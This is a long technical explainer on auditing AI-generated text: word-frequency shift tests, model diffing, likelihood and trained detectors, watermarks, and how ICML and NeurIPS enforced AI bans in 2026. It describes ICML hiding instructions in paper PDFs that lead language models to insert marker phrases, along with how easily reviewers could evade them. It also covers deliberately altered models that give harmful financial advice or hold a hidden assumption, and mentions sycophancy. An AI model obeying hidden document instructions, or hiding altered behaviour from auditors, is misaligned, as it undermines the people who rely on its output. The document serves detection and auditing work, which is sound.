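"The" ranks first by raw increase and "zeugma" by ratio, but "goblin" ranks first by *z*. Monroe and colleagues also suggest making *a* larger for words common in ordinary text, which pulls weakly supported differences towards zero.

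Searching thousands of words calls for a stricter threshold, just as hourly testing does. For 10,000 words, dividing the 5% limit by 10,000 means flagging only words with a *z* above about 4.6 or below about −4.6. "Goblin" in the table doesn't meet this threshold, since about one unchanged word in 10,000 would have a *z* as extreme by chance. With twice as much text at the same rates, its *z* would be about 5.5, which is above the threshold.

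The auditor can also search half of the replies for candidates and then test those candidates on the other half. With 20 candidates, the threshold drops to about 3.0.

The formula treats every word as an independent draw, but a single story about goblins may use the word thirty times. Counting the replies that contain a word at least once avoids this problem. The number of replies needed in each period is then roughly

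$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{2\left(\sqrt{p_2}-\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of replies that contain the word. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false positive rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. OpenAI gave the rise in "goblin" only as a percentage, so suppose that one reply in 10,000 originally contained it. Detecting a 175% rise then takes about 90,000 replies per period, in which the auditor would expect 9 goblins before and 25 after. The 52% rise in "gremlin" would take about 720,000 replies if that word was equally rare.

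Those figures apply only if someone has already suggested the word. To find "goblin" among 10,000 candidates, the auditor has to raise the critical value from 1.96 to about 4.6, which increases the requirement to roughly 340,000 replies per period. A large provider has that many in its logs, but an outside auditor would have to buy them.

Finally, somebody has to read examples of the flagged words in context. When OpenAI did this, most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Reading also helps to separate a change in the model from a change in what people ask. For example, mentions of goblins presumably increase around Halloween even if the model hasn't changed.

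An auditor can also run a placebo comparison, which applies the same search to two periods between which the model did not change. Anything the search flags must then have a cause other than a change in the model. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) found that some words seemed to be 30 times too common in a year before ChatGPT existed. The causes were changes in which journals the database covered and in the headings inside abstracts. Lee corrected for both before looking for signs of AI.

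### Excess vocabulary in scientific papers

The same method can reveal how AI has affected an entire literature. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) studied 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published since 2010. For each of 26,700 words, it extended the linear trend in frequency from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, then measured how far the actual frequency exceeded that projection. This accounts for words that were already becoming more popular.

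They counted 454 excess words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, the peak of the Covid pandemic. The pandemic's excess words were almost all related to its subject matter, such as "respiratory", while those of 2024 were almost all stylistic, such as "delves", which appeared 28 times as often as expected. Reward signals may also be behind these words, since *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) describes training on human preferences as a plausible source.

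If AI is the only reason for the excess, the size of the excess is a minimum for the share of abstracts that went through a model. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so at least 5.2% of abstracts must have gone through a model. By combining many words, Kobak and colleagues raised the minimum to 13.5%. The true share could be much higher, because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of the words.

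Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tried to estimate the share itself. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain a word, *p* the share expected from human writing alone, and *β* the share written with AI. The word can't appear in more than 100% of the AI-assisted papers, so

$$\beta \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the earlier trend predicted 33%, so at least 25% (0.17/0.67) were AI-assisted. With a large set of words, nearly every AI-assisted abstract contains at least one of them, so the minimum comes close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with large standard errors, and took the highest result as their estimate. In simulations, this estimate was within two percentage points of the true share.

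One analysis of the full texts of 1.19 million papers estimated that 77% of those published in 2025 and 89% of those from December showed signs of AI assistance. For abstracts alone, the figures were 53% and 68%. The higher estimates for full texts make sense because authors may have used AI in any part of a paper. The full-text estimates also fit a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used AI for writing assistance.

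The estimate depends on knowing how people would have written in 2025 without AI, and a line fitted to 2018–2022 predicts this less reliably each year. People also pick up the models' vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found words such as "delve" and "meticulous" spreading in spontaneous speech. Other writers now avoid "delve" because it is a known sign of AI. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge both effects and can't say which is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller than the effect of AI editing.

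The estimated share of AI-assisted abstracts depends heavily on the calculation. Lee selected marker words in one half of the Korean journals and measured them in the other half, which gave a minimum of 33.0% for 2026. The estimator of Holzwarth and colleagues gave 72.1% for the Korean abstracts. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as style, the minimum fell to 14.7%. In placebo years, the same calculation never produced more than 2.9%, so the vocabulary has clearly changed, but the share of abstracts behind the change remains uncertain.

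An auditor can't reuse one list of marker words indefinitely. Lee found that the Korean markers changed between 2025 and 2026, as new generations of models appeared. A journal couldn't use even a precise estimate to decide which papers to investigate, because the estimate describes the collection as a whole. The estimate also counts papers in which a model corrected the English.

### What word counts miss

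Two replies can contain the same words and give opposite advice. For example, "Do stop the tablets, and do not wait for your doctor" has the same word counts as "Do not stop the tablets, and do wait for your doctor". Counting phrases would reveal the difference between "not stop" and "not wait", but only if the change affected enough replies.

Rare errors in ordinary language are especially hard to find. Suppose 40% of replies contain the word "not", and an update makes the model leave out the only "not" in one reply per 1,000. The share falls from 40% to 39.9%, and detecting that drop would take nearly four million replies per period. "Goblin" was much easier to find because the word was rare to begin with.

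Writers can also start using a word differently without using it more or less often. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) therefore combines frequency comparisons with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word based on the contexts in which it appears. If a word's neighbours become more or less tightly clustered between two periods, writers may be using it in a different sense.

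Some behaviour can't be reliably detected by searching for particular words. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, distinguish stock phrases of praise from sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. An assistant can praise a question and still correct the mistake in it, or endorse the mistake without any stock praise. To tell these apart, an auditor has to check the claims the model endorsed against the facts.

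### Having a model describe the difference

A language model can compare texts by meaning as well as by wording. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) prompted GPT-3 with samples from two collections and had it propose statements that were true more often of texts in one collection than in the other. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) added a filter. Its system proposed 60 statements, a second model judged how well each one fitted the individual texts, and a statistical test removed those with a p-value above 0.001.

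In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues used a similar method to compare chatbots. They sent 1,000 prompts from real conversations to two models, and a third model listed the differences between each pair of replies. Their software grouped similar differences, and a model summarised each group as one hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables".

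They then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, using a model as the judge. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge sees the described difference. Its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the difference points to the right model, so random guessing would give 50%.

The method found several undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including more tables in the newer preview. A direct count confirmed the increase in tables, from 0.7% of replies to 13.9%. The hypothesis about tables had a frequency of 11.4%, reasonably close to the real difference of 13.2 percentage points.

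Kempf and colleagues also tested the method on two models that researchers had deliberately altered. The first was trained on risky financial advice, and the method correctly identified that it gave harmful advice. This hypothesis was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 80%. The hypothesis was still the most important finding for safety, and an auditor who ranked hypotheses by frequency alone might have missed it.

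The second model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and the method missed this. It instead reported side effects of the training, such as more factual errors. The hypothesis about factual errors had an accuracy of 72% and a frequency of 26.5%, so the altered model seemed to do worse on about 19% of prompts and the original on about 7%. The accuracy of the reported differences therefore doesn't measure how many others the method missed.

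A cheaper method uses a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran other models' replies through one open model and recorded which features became active. They then compared how often each feature appeared in the two sets of replies, much as one would compare word frequencies. Because the features come from the open model, the method also works on replies from closed models.

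On collections with known differences, the top features scored 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tone of voice, where 1 means a feature matches the true difference and 0.5 means it is related. Using language models to propose the differences cost two to eight times as much. Jiang and colleagues also found larger differences with their method. For example, Grok 4 asked about or pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other models.

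Kempf and colleagues later found the two approaches about equally accurate. The autoencoder was better at pinpointing details, such as the characters that draw a table, while the language model described broader behaviour. The autoencoder also missed the assumption about women. When the researchers rechecked the altered model's replies, they found that none contained the assumption, and that few of their prompts were on topics where it might have come up. Prompts about clothes or relationships might have revealed it, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for.

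An auditor with the weights of both models can search for such differences inside them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for two models and shows which features only one of them has. The paper reports a feature linked to censorship of topics sensitive in China, and changing that feature's strength switched the censorship on and off.

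## Deciding whether a text was written by AI

A journal can learn from word counts that models helped with half of its abstracts, but to enforce a ban on AI writing it has to judge individual texts. Depending on what it has access to, it can score a text with a language model, run a detector trained on labelled examples, or use a key to check for a watermark.

### Scoring how predictable a text is

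Language models tend to produce likely tokens, and people do so less consistently. A likelihood detector runs the text through a language model and measures how predictable each token is. The detector needs a model that gives a probability for every token, but it doesn't need examples of AI writing.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare the text with other choices that a model might have made at the same positions:

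$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

Here $\log p(x)$ is the sum of the log probabilities of the text's tokens. The detector keeps the text fixed and draws 10,000 alternative tokens at each position. The total log probability of these alternatives has mean $\tilde{\mu}$ and standard deviation $\tilde{\sigma}$. An earlier method, DetectGPT, rewrote the passage about a hundred times and scored every version, which took 340 times as long.

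If the same model draws the alternatives and scores them, *d* is API-TAIL's standardised surprisal score with the sign reversed, so a high *d* means a text is unusually predictable. In the earlier 30-token example, the expected surprisal was about 25, with a standard deviation of 3.6. A passage with the most likely token 28 times and the second most likely twice would have a total surprisal of about 14, giving a *d* of about 3. A passage with the three tokens 20, 7 and 3 times would score about 0. Bao and colleagues found that AI text typically scored around 3 and human text close to 0.

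Text sampled from the scoring model at temperature 1 would also average 0. The method therefore works only if the suspect model picks likely tokens more often than such sampling would, as models do at low temperatures.

Human prose can score like AI text because *d* measures predictability, whoever the author is. A scientist who writes "these findings suggest that" raises the score by following convention and using likely words where many others were possible. An editor who replaces an odd word with the expected one also raises it. Completely fixed phrases affect the score less. "America" has almost no surprisal after "the United States of", but the expected surprisal there is also almost zero, so the score hardly changes.

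The investigator rarely knows which model to suspect, and closed models don't provide access to all their probabilities. Bao and colleagues used small open models as stand-ins and caught 80% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones, though they tested models from 2023. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the probabilities missing from closed models. Binoculars, another open detector, uses two models and divides the text's perplexity, a measure of its average surprisal, by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are according to the other.

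### Learning from labelled examples

To build a trained classifier, a developer collects and labels human and AI texts, then trains a model to tell them apart. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Tewari (2025) explains in *Fortune* that such a detector can work even if nobody knows which AI tool produced the text. However, its accuracy drops on texts unlike its training examples, which become more outdated with each new generation of models.

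Classifiers seem to learn the style of chatbots in particular. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Pangram and GPTZero were among the most accurate detectors tested and showed some of the largest differences between the two versions.

Many detectors divide a long text into windows. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram scores each segment before it produces an overall score and label. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) reports that GPTZero runs its classifier sentence by sentence. An investigator should be careful about relying on a single flagged window. If each of 20 windows in a human-written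 thesis has an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is about 10%.

A threshold then turns the score into a label. A document score of 0.9 is a number on the developer's own scale, and only tests on texts of known origin can show how often human texts score that high. It doesn't mean that AI wrote 90% of the text, or that there is a 90% probability that the author cheated, since that probability also depends on how common cheating is. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) adds that an AI detector provides no evidence that anyone can check, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source.

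In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after awarding the prize, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the matter was still unsettled when *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the case.

A second detector helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars and a small open version of Pangram on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022, when almost no page contained AI text. Only 0.3% of the pages were flagged by both, about the share expected by chance. Requiring two flags removes most false positives but misses more AI text. On RAID, a public test set, each detector caught about 72% of AI texts, but only 58% were flagged by both. Two detectors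 from the same developer are less useful as a pair. The commercial Pangram 4 tended to miss the same texts as the open version.

### Checking for a watermark

A provider can make its texts easier to recognise by adding a watermark. In the green-list design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens before it chooses each token. It then adds a small amount to the logits of the green ones. If green and red tokens were equally likely before, adding 0.62 raises the chance of choosing a green token from 50% to 65%.

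Readers can't see the pattern, but someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green ones and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and *γ* is 0.5. Chance would give about 100, so *z* is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would have that many green tokens.

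This false positive rate follows from the mathematics, so the investigator doesn't need human writing samples to estimate it. Conventional prose is no more likely to be green than unusual prose, although repeated phrases can distort the count. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) points out that the test's power still depends on the length of the text. With the same 65% share of green tokens, a 50-token text has a *z* of only 2.1. The watermark is also weak wherever only one token is plausible, because a small push toward green tokens can't change the choice.

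A watermark can be checked only if the provider switches it on and either shares the key or runs the check for others. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark is not evidence that a human wrote the text.

It is unclear how many providers watermark their text in 2026. Google has developed a watermarking system called SynthID-Text, and the EU's marking duty gives other providers a reason to adopt a similar one, although older systems have until December to comply. Conference organisers who can't rely on providers sometimes plant a hidden-instruction marker instead.

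### How much text a detector needs

A likelihood detector averages its evidence over tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more. If the average score of human writing is the same at every length, a threshold with a false positive rate of *α* at $n_0$ tokens has this rate at *n* tokens:

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the threshold in standard deviations, which is 2.33 when α is 1%. A threshold that flags 1% of 200-token human texts would flag 12% of 50-token ones.

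Janga and Zhan tested detectors on passages of different lengths from encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. They set a threshold for Binoculars on 200-token passages, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. At that threshold, it flagged 17% of human passages with 50 tokens and 29% of those with 10. A simpler detector, which uses only the average log probability, flagged just 1% of human passages with 10 tokens, probably because any text looks less predictable when the model has little context. But it also missed nearly all the AI text at that length.

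Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average false positive rate at 5%, but it couldn't make up for the lack of evidence in short passages. With these thresholds, Binoculars caught 11% of AI passages with 10 tokens, 22% with 50 and 59% with 200. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should return no verdict at lengths where its power is too low. If they required a power of 80%, none of their three detectors would give a verdict on any passage of up to 200 tokens.

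A threshold that gives the intended false positive rate on average can still give a much higher or lower rate in a particular genre. On 50-token passages, the simpler detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from the news.

### What outside audits found

Developers report excellent results for their own detectors, but they choose the test texts, and a detector does best on texts like those it learned from. Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy, according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. In its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the company compared its detector with two competitors on ten kinds of text and found that only its own had both few false positives and few false negatives.

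Visokay and colleagues measured both effects on the open version of Pangram. It appeared to catch 90% of fully AI-generated English texts, but only 73% once they excluded a dataset that the developer had used for training. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a standard test set, but it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, so a free version's errors are a poor guide to those of the paid product.

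The research institute Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 established authors and predated ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, either from a plain prompt or in imitation of one of the authors.

| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
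| AI passages missed, plain prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI passages missed, imitated fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| AI passages missed, imitated blog posts | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| AI passages missed, imitated scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Most of Originality.ai's false positives were in fiction, where it flagged 10% of human passages. The other two detectors flagged none of the 495 human passages, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on their false positive rates at about 0.6%. But the passages came from 99 authors, five each. If passages by the same author tend to get the same verdict, the effective sample size is closer to 99 and the limit is closer to 3%.

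*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used a larger sample of ordinary writers. It tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays of 250 to 500 words from applicants to an American master's programme. GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label was wrong for 0.1% to 0.3% of essays written before ChatGPT, depending on the year, and Pangram's "AI" label was wrong for at most 0.1%. Both detectors also have a "mixed" label for texts with some AI writing. Counting that label too raised Pangram's error rate on these essays to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

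Each applicant submitted about five essays, so under the looser rule 6% to 12% of applicants would have had at least one essay wrongly flagged. Isley and colleagues couldn't measure how many AI essays the detectors missed, because they didn't know which later applicants had used AI.

Careless preparation of the text can also produce false alarms. After Isley and colleagues removed leftover headers, formatting and essay questions from their files, 1,015 labels were different, and 865 of those had changed from AI to not AI. An investigator who pastes the exam question in with the answer may get a flag that the student's own words would not have triggered.

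An earlier audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), let the user set a cap on false positives. Pangram was the only tool that met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. BFI's 2025 summary of the work, published under the same title, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the three commercial tools did reasonably well on medium and long passages but lost accuracy below 50 words.

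These audits aren't fully independent of the detector companies. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access, and Pangram gave credits to Visokay and colleagues, who say the company had no influence on their decisions. The results apply only to the versions tested, since a developer can update a detector without notice.

### Second-language writers and other languages

The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays but almost none by American eighth-graders. The essays that every detector flagged had especially low perplexity, which suggests that a limited vocabulary made them predictable.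 The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary.

Later tests had more mixed results. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin, which sells a detector, responded that its tool had a significant gap only on texts below its 300-word minimum. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is good evidence about one current commercial detector, but applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many students.

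Other detectors still perform badly. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared original and edited versions of academic writing by non-native speakers to separate the effect of language from the effects of subject and author. Janga and Zhan report that the 13 detectors it tested had false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and that editing style affected the results.

The direction of the bias can depend on the language. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native writers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native writers. A likelihood detector should therefore be less likely to flag them, the opposite of what happened in English.

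Detection is much weaker outside English. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in other languages, the open version caught 36% and Binoculars caught 15%. The AI texts came from 2023-era models, so these figures may not hold for current ones. Public detectors can also produce many false positives in languages that were rare in their training data. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one detector flagged 28 of 33 valid passages of human-written Kazakh.

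### Estimating the share of AI text in a collection

A detector that is too unreliable to accuse anyone can still help to estimate how common AI text is. Visokay and colleagues mention a method by Liang and colleagues that doesn't judge individual documents at all. It treats the collection as a mixture of human and AI writing and infers the AI share from word frequencies:

$$P_{\text{collection}} = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{AI}}$$

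Suppose a word appears in 5% of human sentences, 25% of AI sentences and 8% of the sentences in a collection. The estimated AI share of the collection, *α*, is then (8 − 5)/(25 − 5), or 15%. With 10,000 independent sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 18%, and measuring many words instead of one makes the estimate more precise. But a sentence that contains the word is slightly more likely to be human than AI, because human sentences are much more common in the collection.

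The excess-vocabulary method of Holzwarth and colleagues needs only a forecast of human writing. The mixture method also needs samples of AI writing, and its estimate will be wrong if the authors used different models or prompts from those used to generate the samples.

Visokay and colleagues corrected the detectors' flags for their errors. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate false positive rates separately for pages of different lengths, languages and types of website. They estimated that by August 2026, about 24% of the web pages in their population contained text that AI had generated or edited. The estimate was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages without English. The 17% figure is less certain because it depends on how often the open Pangram model misses AI text in dozens of languages, and nobody has tested the model in many of them.

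### Texts that people and models wrote together

A student may write an essay and have a model correct the grammar, or have a model write it and then change every sentence. "Written by AI" could refer to the ideas, the first draft or most of the final words. *BAID* (2025) observes that most detectors assume a text is either wholly human or wholly AI. Detectors with more than these two labels define AI writing differently from many rules. For example, GPTZero's "AI" label includes human text that a model has rewritten.

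Visokay and colleagues compared detectors on 258 texts that people had written with current models, which typically supplied about three-quarters of the tokens. The open version of Pangram flagged 94% of the texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%. The Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which AI had written less than a quarter of the tokens. Those flags would be correct under a ban on any AI help but false positives under a ban on mostly AI-written texts.

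Commercial detectors can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles that Pangram had labelled, half as AI and half as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI and GPTZero as human. The comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

A rule that allows, say, 20% AI text would be especially hard to enforce. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes tests of whether detectors could identify the AI sentences in co-written texts. The detectors did poorly when the segments were short, the authorship alternated often, or people had edited the AI's sentences.

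An organiser who forbids texts written wholly by AI can treat only the "AI" label as a violation. This label had the lowest false positive rates in the admissions essays. An organiser who bans any AI help must also count the "mixed" label, which leads to many more false positives. Neither choice fits a rule that permits AI only for grammar correction, because permitted uses may be difficult to separate from other uses, as Jabarian and Imas note.

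## How two conferences enforced bans on AI writing in 2026

In 2026, two large machine learning conferences took action against hundreds of people they believed had broken their AI rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) searched peer reviews for phrases it had planted. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) ran a commercial detector on its position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of presenting new results.

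### ICML's rules for reviewers

ICML received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. Many were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review because they had submitted papers. ICML set two policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models at any stage of reviewing, except inadvertently through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or write the review. ICML could reject the submissions of reviewers who broke their policy.

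The conference's organisers describe the enforcement in a blog post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). It states that everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or agreed to accept either policy. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) states that 486 reviewers who joined during the reviewing period were an exception and had to follow Policy A.

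### Phrases hidden in the papers

ICML hid an instruction in the PDF of each paper for language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. A person reading the PDF would not normally see the instruction, but a language model would. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would contain the phrases, and the organisers could search for them.

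The organisers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a dictionary of about 170,000. This gives more than 14 billion possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion.

The chance of wrongly flagging a review is higher than that, because a review can contain several of the dictionary's phrases by coincidence. If it contains *m* of the *N* phrases, the chance that both of the drawn phrases are among them is

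$$\frac{m(m-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For a review with eight dictionary phrases, the chance of a false flag is about one in 500 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A contained eight, the chance of at least one false flag would be about one in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues give the same figure for their own test but don't show the calculation, so eight is only an illustration.

ICML adapted the method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The paper's proof for a single phrase assumes only that the organisers draw the phrase at random, independently of what the reviewer writes. If a human review contains *k* of the *N* candidate phrases, the chance that it contains the drawn one is *k*/*N*, whatever the reviewer's style. A search for words typical of AI could flag the same reviewer every time, but with a random draw for each paper, that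 reviewer would be flagged again only by chance.

Rao and colleagues checked the reasoning on 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They first used a list of 1,000 rare technical terms. The average review contained 4.56 of them, so they expected a coincidental match in 0.46% of reviews and observed one in 0.4%. They then used a list of 109,989 invented citations, each with a surname and a year. The average review contained 0.03 of these, so they expected about 0.003 false flags in the whole collection and found none.

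This calculation covers only coincidences. A reviewer who discovers the hidden instruction might quote it in the review to warn the organisers, so a person checked every flagged review at ICML.

The test's power depends on how often models follow the instruction and how often reviewers leave the phrases in. In experiments the organisers ran shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

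### What the markers caught and missed

ICML found that 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those under Policy A, violated the policy. It deleted these reviews, which came from 506 reviewers. It also removed 51 of the reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they were responsible, about 2% of all submissions.

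A flag showed only that the reviewer had used a model at some point, which was enough to break Policy A. The organisers made no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The same test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under Policy B, but ICML took no action on them. Policy B allowed reviewers to upload a paper and have the model polish their text, so a planted phrase in one of those reviews did not prove a breach.

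Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that the markers might catch only some of the "most egregious and careless uses". The method was public for almost the whole review period and was easy to get around.

Two later measurements suggest that the markers missed most violations. One is an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, in which 165 of 732 reviewers under Policy A (22.5%) admitted using a language model. ICML had flagged fewer than 5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under that policy, and the survey excluded the flagged reviewers. Some of the admitted uses could not have triggered a marker, because a reviewer can ask a chatbot to polish a draft without uploading the paper. Only about 7% of all reviewers answered the survey, so the true rate could be quite different.

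Kim and colleagues also ran the Pangram detector on a sample of reviews. They compared reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and whom ICML had randomly assigned to one. Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under Policy A and 35.4% under Policy B. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the ban reduced AI use. It is weaker evidence of how much AI use remained, because Pangram makes mistakes and the reviews it didn't classify as human-written include some it labelled "mixed".

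### NeurIPS's rule for authors

ICML could plant markers because it supplied the papers that reviewers might upload. NeurIPS wanted to enforce a rule on authors, who write their papers before the conference receives them, so it had to judge the finished text.

The NeurIPS position paper track required people to write the final paper substantially themselves. They could use AI only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes, and they had to declare how they had used it. The track's chairs explained in a blog post (NeurIPS, 2026) that AI text can depart from what its authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it.

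They used version 3.3.2 of Pangram, which by default divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI text and flags the window if that probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged.

The chairs compared their submissions with papers from other venues, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The table shows the results with the default windows.

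| Papers | Number | Score of at least 50% | Score of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The FAccT papers from 2022 serve as a control because they predate ChatGPT and resemble many position papers. None scored 50% or more. By the rule of three, up to about 1.9% of similar human papers could still reach that score, or 18 papers in a collection the size of NeurIPS's. False positives are therefore very unlikely to explain most of the high scores, though they could explain a few. The comparison is imperfect because the FAccT papers had all been accepted, while the NeurIPS papers were submissions.

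### Smaller windows and a test on ten passages

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an author broke the rule, because Pangram can flag a 300-word window when AI wrote only a small part of it. The chairs therefore tried windows of about 100 and 50 words, which should locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less text to analyse.

The chairs generated ten position papers with ChatGPT to see how much AI text the smaller windows would miss. All ten scored 100% with the default windows. Seven scored at least 90% with 100-word windows, and none did with 50-word windows. They chose 100 words, which reduced the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

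This choice protected authors who had used AI lightly, but it let more AI-written papers through. A sample of ten is too small to show how many, since with seven detected, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

The chairs also tested whether Pangram would flag permitted uses. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 do tasks ranging from proofreading it to rewriting its argument or writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses and flagged clearly forbidden ones. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less of the text.

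With no flags in ten passages, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is 26%. Even at that rate, a paper with 50 windows would almost never have 45 falsely flagged if the errors were independent. But they aren't independent when one person wrote all the windows and edited them with the same tool. An author whose normal style resembles AI writing could get false flags throughout a paper, and ten passages are too few to show how common such authors are.

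Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written after a model had polished them.

### The decision thresholds

The chairs combined the scores with other information about the authors.

| Action | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Rejection | At least 80% | An author submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or had another paper rejected | 79 |
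| Rejection | At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 |
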